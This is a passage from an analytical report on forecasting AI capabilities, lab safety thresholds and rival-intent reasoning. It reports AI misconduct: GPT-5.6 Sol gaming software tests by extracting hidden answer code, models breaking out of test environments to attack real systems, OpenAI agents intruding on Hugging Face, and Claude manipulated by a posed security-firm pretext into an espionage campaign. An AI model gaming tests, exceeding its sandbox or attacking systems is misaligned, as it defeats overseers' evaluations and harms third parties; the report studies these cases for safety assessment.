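The forecast also depends on which tasks METR uses. On its earlier suite of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would give a horizon of 122 hours after a year instead of 206. The new suite lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a lab could raise its score by training on similar work, perhaps without intending to.

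Even the 12-hour starting point is uncertain. METR recalculated it using only private tasks and got 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's analyst suspects that a handful of tasks had a large effect on the result. In another check, the analyst changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This improved the record but lowered the horizon from 12 hours to nine, because the fitted curve became steeper. Starting from 7 hours 11 minutes with the 196-day doubling time gives a horizon of 26 hours after a year, an eighth of the highest forecast.

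Forecasters also have to choose the shape of the curve. For models up to March 2025, METR found that steady doubling fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, in which each doubling comes faster than the last. Some forecasters still expect doublings to speed up eventually, because an AI able to do any human task would have no upper limit on its horizon. In a note on the metric's limitations, one of its creators at METR (2026) warned how much this assumption matters in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Changing a single setting, for which there is little data, can move the model's forecast for the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

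### When models outgrow the test

By spring 2026 the best models had nearly reached the limit of what METR's task suite can measure. Claude Mythos Preview scored at least 16 hours, and METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the rest take. Its analysis suggests that a typical estimate can be wrong by a factor of up to four. These errors probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, which would inflate the scores of the strongest models.

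Adding longer tasks to a benchmark is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. Assessors may therefore become unable to measure a trend just as its values become most alarming.

Cheating caused a different problem when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon depended on how METR counted such attempts:

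| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

METR's rule suits a customer who wants the task done as agreed. Someone assessing hacking threats might count at least some of these attempts as successes, since finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment is a skill an attacker would want.

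METR treated none of the three figures as reliable. It concluded from scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That is a reasonable way to handle a doubtful measurement, but it is partly circular. If evaluators use the trend to judge an unusual result, they may be slow to notice that the trend has changed.

### AISI's hacking trend

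The British institute AISI applies the same idea to cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Later models exceeded both trends.

The November estimate implied that task length would grow about 2.8 times in a year, so models that could do one hour of an expert's hacking work would reach eight hours in two years. The February estimate implied almost sixfold growth, and only 14 months to reach eight hours. A two-year British plan to strengthen government networks would have looked adequate in November but too slow by February.

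The next models had at least two possible explanations. Progress might have sped up again, or it might have made an unusually large jump, after which the old pace would resume. A few models were not enough to tell which. But the official could no longer treat 4.7 months as a worst case, and since both estimates had proved too slow, it made sense to allow for the next one being too slow as well.

### From test scores to harm

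Even a reliable forecast of scores would not show what models can do outside the test. According to METR's note on limitations, time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most projects that take months require people to work together.

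Automatic scoring may make progress look more general than it is, because labs can train models on anything a computer can mark. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found faster progress on three metrics, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI cautions that other work may not have sped up as much. In November 2026, METR widened its tests to include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, as described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at grading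 philosophical arguments.

The success rate that matters depends on the kind of harm. One success in many attempts may be enough for a criminal, but an army that wants to disable an air-defence system at a set hour needs near certainty. The same 12-hour horizon could therefore indicate a serious criminal threat but only a modest military one. METR would need a much larger set of tests to measure the horizon at a 99% success rate.

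Doubling a model's time horizon also doesn't double the danger. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. Hours of human work are a more meaningful unit than test points, but they still don't show how much more harm a model could do. A model that goes from a 10-hour to a 20-hour horizon may gain nothing useful to an attacker, or it may become able to complete an intrusion it previously had to abandon.

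Evaluators also use trends as evidence that a new model adds little risk. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement. This inference was reasonable while horizons were far below what METR thought dangerous. As horizons lengthen, a model that is on trend can still be the first to pose a new threat.

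### How official documents word the trend

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber defence, uses intelligence agencies' probability terms in its forecasts. In January 2024 it judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. On the British scale, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95%. But the centre did not say how large the increase would be, so the forecast would have been correct whether attacks rose by 5% or fivefold.

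Its May 2025 assessment, which looked ahead to 2027, was easier to test. The centre considered it unlikely (roughly 25 to 35% on the British probability scale) that advanced attacks would be fully automated from start to finish before 2027, and expected skilled people to remain involved. In July and August 2026, companies and evaluators disclosed several cases in which AI models had broken out of their test environments and acted against real systems. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI could now hack autonomously from start to finish.

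The assessment was not clearly wrong, because analysts could dispute whether those intrusions were "advanced" in the centre's sense, and events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. But a minister who took "unlikely" to mean that no such intrusion would happen before 2027 would have been unprepared.

More than 100 experts wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026, with the backing of some 30 governments. It treats slower progress, continued progress at the current rate and sharp acceleration as all plausible up to 2030. According to Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, METR's graph is one of the report's key references. The range fairly summarizes the disagreement, but because the report doesn't give probabilities, an official can choose whichever future suits a policy he or she already prefers.

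The Federation of American Scientists also describes three views of AI's future. People who think AI is largely a "mirage" worry about fraud and wasted investment, those who consider it a "normal technology" worry about how institutions adopt it, and those who expect an "autonomous power" worry about losing control. The federation advises policymakers to ask what evidence would change their minds, and whether it would arrive before they have to act. Timing matters because estimates can change quickly, as when AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell by about 40% in three months.

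### What national security professionals expect

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed people who read such forecasts as part of their work. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that ran the survey, sent 350 invitations through professional contacts and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. All the respondents were based in the United States. Of them, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service, and 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy.

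| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Adversarial misuse among the top three AI threats to US security | 72% |
| Year AI reaches human level in all fields | Median 2032; 80% expect it by 2035 |
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; middle half of answers from 15% to 75% |
| Reliable warning signs before human-level AI | 39% confident, 39% sceptical |
| Chance of at least 10% that AI causes a catastrophe with over 10 million deaths before 2050 | 26% |
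| AI's effect on the risk of US–China escalation | 54% expect an increase, 7% a reduction |

The sample was not random, and people who already worry about AI were probably more likely to answer. The survey's funder, the Future of Life Institute, hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The results are better evidence of the views of engaged American specialists than of those of the wider security establishment.

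The median respondent saw a one-in-three chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, yet about three quarters gave less than a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2050. These answers are hard to reconcile unless respondents understood loss of control quite broadly. Many may have been thinking of incidents that people could contain. OpenAI disclosed one such incident on 21 July, six days after the survey closed.

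In the report's foreword, the institute's chief executive and a retired general write that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. But that majority is 61% of only the 56 people who gave usable answers about both the risk and the acceptable level, or about 34 people, less than a third of the sample.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the expected dates are close to those of professional forecasters and see this as a sign of a capability leap that different groups can recognize. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the groups had reached it independently, but officials who work on AI policy may well have read the same forecasts and seen the same METR graph.

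### How earlier forecasts turned out

Experts have often underestimated progress on benchmarks. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, gave 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

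METR's original trend also underestimated short-run growth. Its March 2025 paper reported that horizons doubled about every seven months, which implies growth of about 2.4 times in nine months. According to METR's note on limitations, horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper. The paper had mentioned that progress might have accelerated in 2024, but many readers remembered only the seven-month figure.

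Some specialists underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal company data. It found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

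Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also cautioned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it is. The lower end of METR's range matches the upper end of Greenblatt's.

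AI agents' performance on real work has improved more slowly than an extension of METR's graph would suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Mythos Preview had already reached a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's suite. Part of the difference may be that METR bases task length on how long people who don't know the project take. A task that takes a freelancer 16 hours could take an OpenAI employee much less time.

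Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between real work and the forecasts is growing. Naam found that the length of real research task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than an extended METR trend would predict. This is compatible with OpenAI's rising success rates. Putting OpenAI's results for the two groups of tasks into METR's formula gives a 50% horizon, the task length agents complete half the time, that rose from under one hour to just over two, while the 80% horizon barely changed. This calculation is rough because it extrapolates two results well beyond the task lengths OpenAI reported, but it suggests that agents may be getting better at hard tasks without becoming much more dependable on easy ones.

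Naam and Zvi disagree about whether AI progress is ahead of or behind AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superhuman. Naam thinks the real-world tasks AI can complete are far shorter than in the scenario, while Zvi thinks the speed-up in research is several months ahead of it. Both could be right, since AI can make a laboratory much faster while its staff still direct and correct the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that they mostly use AI this way.

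## How AI labs decide that a model is a threat

A trend line may show roughly when a dangerous ability will arrive, but a lab has to judge each model before releasing it. The leading labs do this under written safety policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the lab has said it will add safeguards. Anthropic's policy is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Both companies wrote their policies voluntarily, but such policies have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

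### From attacker to safeguard

A lab starts with a threat model, a description of a kind of attacker and the harm they might do with the AI's help. Three thresholds have mattered most in 2026. CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological weapons, come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The third, a cyber threshold, appears in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

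| Threshold | Attacker | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significantly help them make or obtain, and use, a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Replace the world-leading specialist the team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon |
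| OpenAI, Critical cyber | Anyone with access, or the model itself | Find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

In terms of Singer's formula, the lab assumes hostile intent, since some users of a popular model will be hostile. It estimates only how much the model adds to their capability.

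Next, the lab lists the steps that the attacker would have to complete. Someone who wants to cause an epidemic must choose a pathogen, obtain it, produce enough of it and release it, and failure at any step ends the attack. If an attack has five steps and a beginner has a 50% chance of completing each, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. A model that makes one step certain raises this to 6%, but a model that raises the chance at every step to 70% raises it to 17%. Modest help with every step can therefore be more dangerous than perfect help with one, so asking a model single questions is a poor test of the threat.

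The lab then measures uplift, meaning how much the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company released to vetted users on 1 September alongside Fable 5.1, a public version with stricter safeguards. For many tests, Anthropic used an earlier version without safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks; Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. On questions about virology images, it scored 0.58, compared with 0.22 for human experts. But on a test of designing DNA that could evade suppliers' safety screening, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens.

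Experts also planned attacks with the model and scored its uplift from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

Finally, the lab compares the results with its thresholds and chooses safeguards. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. It protects such models with classifiers (programs that scan exchanges and block dangerous ones) and exempts vetted researchers. It also pays outsiders who find ways around the safeguards and guards the models' weights against theft.

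### The "cannot rule out" rule

Tests seldom prove that a model can or can't help someone build a weapon, so if a lab can't rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, it applies the safeguards for that threshold anyway. Unnecessary safeguards usually do far less harm than a missed danger.

Anthropic used this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had decided that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. Opus 4 did so much better on the tests that Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3, though it had not determined that the model required it. Anthropic later explained that it worried Opus 4 might help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* says the company also acted early so that it could test and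 improve the safeguards before it needed them.

The rule is easy to misreport. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, only that it was close enough that they couldn't rule it out. The headline alone could suggest that Anthropic had found the model dangerous.

OpenAI has acted on similar grounds at High, the level below Critical in its framework. In June 2025, it announced stronger safeguards as its models approached High in biology, a threshold that concerns much the same kind of novice as CB-1. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

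The rule becomes less informative as models improve. Once a model scores near the top of every test, the lab can rule out little, and the safeguards become permanent. According to its *Transparency Hub*, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 in July 2026, and did the same for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The company's system card for Mythos 5.1 says it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards are already in place. That is a sensible use of staff time, but it leaves outsiders with less evidence about what the models can do.

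### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra as a precaution, and less than four weeks later it concluded that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out such capabilities, and it announced this the next day. It immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra met the threshold.

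Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web-page code. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running the browser. It also took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

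This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws. But to meet the threshold, it must be able to do so in "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's published examples involve browser software and one operating system. OpenAI has to judge from those examples whether Astra could do the same in power grids or banks.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September even though the model had reached Critical, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections. The framework allows a release if the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI itself decides whether they do. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring have to catch the roughly one in 12 that Astra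 did not refuse.

OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Its safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, some of it unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Those interruptions are a drawback of caution, and some would affect defenders who could use Astra to repair flaws.

OpenAI also considered the model as a possible attacker. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built tests that tempted a model to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard or impossible task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra never did. Such tests are the closest thing a lab has to evidence about a model's intent, but they cover only the temptations that the testers thought of.

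### Why Anthropic reached CB-1 but not CB-2

For CB-2, Anthropic based its judgement of Mythos 5.1 on weaknesses that experts noticed while working with the model, and did not apply the "cannot rule out" rule in the same way. The model rarely produced new ideas, tended to return to the same design, and made optimistic plans until someone challenged it. It also sometimes misrepresented published findings, and some of its numbers turned out to be guesses. A specialist might catch these mistakes, but the team in the CB-2 threat model is trying to manage without one.

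Some of Anthropic's own results suggest the opposite. In one exercise, five biologists worked with AI specialists and the model on a plan to protect crops from an engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans by general biologists from those by plant-disease specialists, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5.1 matched the best performers in the American labour market on a test of designing RNA sequences.

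The judgement has become harder with each model. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of Anthropic's June 2026 card, called the judgement "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards. A strict "cannot rule out" rule would make it difficult to place such a model below CB-2. Since February, however, Anthropic has put less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing overall risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of its tests of Mythos Preview.

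Anthropic had also reworded CB-2 in May. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new one requires the model to replace a world-leading specialist. The June finding might have met the old wording. There is a good argument for the change, which Anthropic calls a clarification, because almost any useful research tool would help a team of trained biologists. But Anthropic made it shortly before publishing its hardest case so far, and outsiders have reason to ask for a fuller explanation.

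The practical effect was smaller than the labels suggest, because Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and 5.1 broader biological safeguards than it gave weaker models such as Opus 5, roughly as its plan for CB-2 models sets out.

An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but objects that the decision may depend on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic has not disclosed any independent check of the biological and chemical risk. It also estimates that the people in the RNA comparison had two to ten times as many resources as the model, so the test may understate what the model can do. The objection about experts is serious because one of the three chemists disagreed completely with the other two.

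### A laboratory test of the novice threat

CB-1 concerns what a beginner can do in a laboratory, but most tests measure only a model's answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomized trial of beginners so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless versions of steps used to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

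The AI group had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. These included Opus 4, so the trial also tested the decision Anthropic had made weeks earlier. Participants had no procedure to follow and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
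|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among those who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main measure, the difference between the groups was one person. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

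In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. More people in the AI group than in the other group reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, which suggests that AI gave some real help. But the models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

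The result is good evidence against the strongest fears of 2025, when models were already beating experts on written biology tests, because access to those models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to activate ASL-3, since that decision required only doubt about whether the model met the threshold, and the trial reduced that doubt without removing it. Anthropic's threshold gives no number for "significantly help", so a 1.4-fold improvement could support arguments that a model meets it or that it doesn't.

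The trial also measured an average, while a real threat might come from the most able or persistent user. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although checking the health of cells is partly visual. But the trial was easier than a real attack in some respects, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials or carry out the whole process.

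Later models are more capable and their users more experienced, so Hong and colleagues advise against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. No comparable trial with 2026 models has appeared. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading labs founded, helped fund the trial. The labs have an interest in a reassuring result, but the funders had no authority over the trial's design, and the researchers registered their main measure in advance.

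### How labs learn what attackers want

Labs assume that an attacker exists when they test a model's capabilities, but they can also look for real attackers. Anyone who uses a model on a lab's servers leaves a record of requests, accounts and payments. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case, in which the company's threat intelligence team investigated a group it named GTG-1002.

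In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity by a group that was using Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got Claude to cooperate by posing as a security firm testing defences, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, according to Paul Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the targets, informed government agencies and added new classifiers, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*.

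A lab can't tell from a single request to look for weaknesses in a network whether the user is a security tester or a spy, but dozens of such requests against unrelated organizations are much harder to explain innocently. OpenAI uses the same idea in Astra's safeguards, which assess several conversations together and refuse more requests from accounts the company considers risky.

Anthropic said with high confidence that GTG-1002 was a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Investigators usually judge this by comparing a group's network addresses, working hours, tools and targets with those of known groups. Anthropic published its conclusion but little of this evidence. Security researchers complained that the report lacked technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders could use to check their own networks. Some also doubted that Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic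 claimed.

Anthropic's evidence is strongest for what its own records contain, such as the accounts, the requests and the targets. The 80 to 90% figure comes from the same records but depends on how Anthropic counted the work. The claim of state sponsorship depends most on information from elsewhere, and outsiders can't judge it from the report. Even if Anthropic is right, spying by one group is weak evidence of what Beijing would do with AI in a war.

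Account records also miss anyone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately. Malpedia, a library of malware research, lists 37 group labels for Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. A longer list could mean more attackers or better detection. If the number falls in future, attackers may have moved to models such as Kimi K3, which they can run without any lab watching.

### How beliefs about rivals enter safety policies

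Labs also make assumptions about each other. Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment in February. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

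Anthropic's current policy describes a collective action problem, in which each lab's caution achieves little unless the others are cautious too. If one lab paused while others continued, the least careful labs would set the pace, and the paused lab could no longer do safety research on the latest models. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

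The policy therefore makes Anthropic's strictest commitments depend on what its rivals do. The promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but the promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguard is not limited to those models.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer has a significant lead |
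| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed those measures, and delay if necessary |
| Strong evidence that one competitor has a better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and announce the adjustment.

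Anthropic's commitments may soon matter. Its threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace of progress that plausibly comes from AI and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling, but in October METR estimated a roughly twofold speedup, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic's policy does not commit it to delay if it reaches this threshold with a careless or secretive rival close behind, which is probably the most likely situation. Published estimates of China's lag range from six weeks to a year, so analysts could easily disagree about whether a competitor will "soon" have such a model.

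Supporters of the change can point out that a promise the company expects to break is worth little. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and requires the company to publish regular reports on its models' risks. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create the danger anyway, its board must approve the report.

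Many critics think Anthropic broke its word. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now consider labs' safety commitments worthless. Pointing to competitors also has a logical problem. If three labs release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that its own adds little to the risk from the other two, and none has a reason to stop.

Labs also handle doubt about rivals differently from doubt about their own models. Anthropic added safeguards when it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would help a novice, but its promise to delay no longer applies when it can't rule out that a competitor will soon catch up. Both choices can be reasonable, but being freed from the promise also suits the company's commercial interests, so its evidence about rivals needs outside scrutiny at least as much as its evidence about weapons.

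Labs can still choose to pause. In its policy, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even where no commitment requires it. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, without making the pause conditional on what its competitors did. But it did so after its agents had broken into another company's systems, so the pause is weak evidence that a lab would stop before anything had gone wrong.

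## Worst-case and self-interest readings of an adversary

Governments cannot test a rival's intentions the way an AI lab can test its own model for dangerous abilities, so analysts infer them from speeches, budgets, weapons and past behaviour. Political scientists disagree about how much anyone can learn this way. Offensive realists, the best known of whom is John Mearsheimer, think that states can almost never be confident about each other's aims and therefore have to plan for hostility. Critics such as Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd think that a state's actions reveal a good deal about what it wants, and that governments can use this to avoid needless conflict.

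### Why intentions are hard to know

*The Gathering Storm* (Mearsheimer, 2010) argues that analysts can see and count a rival's weapons but cannot observe its intentions, which exist only in the minds of leaders who may lie about them. Experts still disagree about whether the Soviet Union wanted to dominate Europe and Asia, decades after it collapsed. Analysts studying a current government usually have less evidence than those experts.

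Even a correct reading of a state's intent can go out of date, because intent can change faster than capability and nobody knows who will run Chinese or American foreign policy in ten years. Mearsheimer applies this reasoning to both countries. In 2010, Chinese leaders could see that the United States had been at war for 14 of the 21 years since the Cold War ended, and they could not know what a future president would want. Since no higher authority will rescue a state that guesses wrong, he concludes that each state is safest when it is much stronger than all the others.

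In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), Sebastian Rosato of the University of Notre Dame examined the clues analysts use to judge a state's intentions and found none of them reliable. He set out the main objections in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*.

| Clue | Why it might show peaceful intent | Rosato's objection |
|---|---|---|
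| Goals | The state wants only to be secure | It may seek security by eliminating its rivals |
| Ideology | States trust those that share their beliefs | Germany fought four other liberal powers in the First World War |
| Democracy | Voters hold leaders back | Leaders have better information and can win voters over |
| Weapons | The state buys mainly defensive ones | Most weapons serve both purposes |
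| Institutions | The state has accepted rules against aggression | Nobody can force a powerful state to obey them |
| Past behaviour | The state has rarely used force | Leaders and circumstances change |

Rosato adds that states have reasons to mislead others about their intentions. An aggressor may act peacefully so that its victim relaxes, and a peaceful state may act tough to deter attack.

These objections vary in strength. Many historians would not call Germany under the Kaiser a liberal state, so the First World War is a poor test of whether liberal states trust each other. The objection about weapons is stronger for AI than for tanks because AI is dual-use.

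The case for assuming the worst also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If powerful AI gave one country a "decisive strategic advantage", that country could get its way in every area of power indefinitely. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider it far from clear that this is possible, since the country would also have to reduce the harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. But a government that takes the possibility seriously may fear that if it wrongly trusts an adversary, it will have no chance to correct the mistake.

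### What behaviour can reveal

Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied to Rosato's article in *Correspondence* (2015). A general answer to this kind of argument is that fallible clues can still be useful. Governments already rely on them. British submarines carry enough nuclear warheads to destroy many American cities, yet Washington does not treat Britain as a threat. If it planned for the worst from every state that could do harm, it would have no basis for deciding which ones to watch.

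States also differ in why they arm. Glaser's *Rational Theory of International Politics* distinguishes states that worry about their security from those that act out of "greed". In his theory, a state's best strategy depends on its motives, its military capabilities and what it knows about its adversary's motives. Two states that worry about their security may therefore do better by cooperating, if each can learn enough about the other's motives.

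Under a self-interest reading, leaders who depend on trade, fear retaliation or face opponents at home have reasons to hold back even if they dislike the other side. In a debate with Mearsheimer published by the Carnegie Endowment (2004), his opponent argued that China's leaders appeared to realize that they could not dislodge the United States and would do better to spread their influence cautiously. But leaders who hold back because they would fail may stop doing so once they could succeed. Mearsheimer made much the same point in 2010, when he wrote that a China with little offensive capability could not reveal much about what it would do with more.

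But intentions can also change for the better, and other states' behavior can influence them in either direction. RAND's *Shaping China's Ambitions* (2022) disputes Mearsheimer's claim that China is bound to become militarily aggressive, and warns that American policy based on this claim could make the rivalry more dangerous.

### Can a peaceful state prove it?

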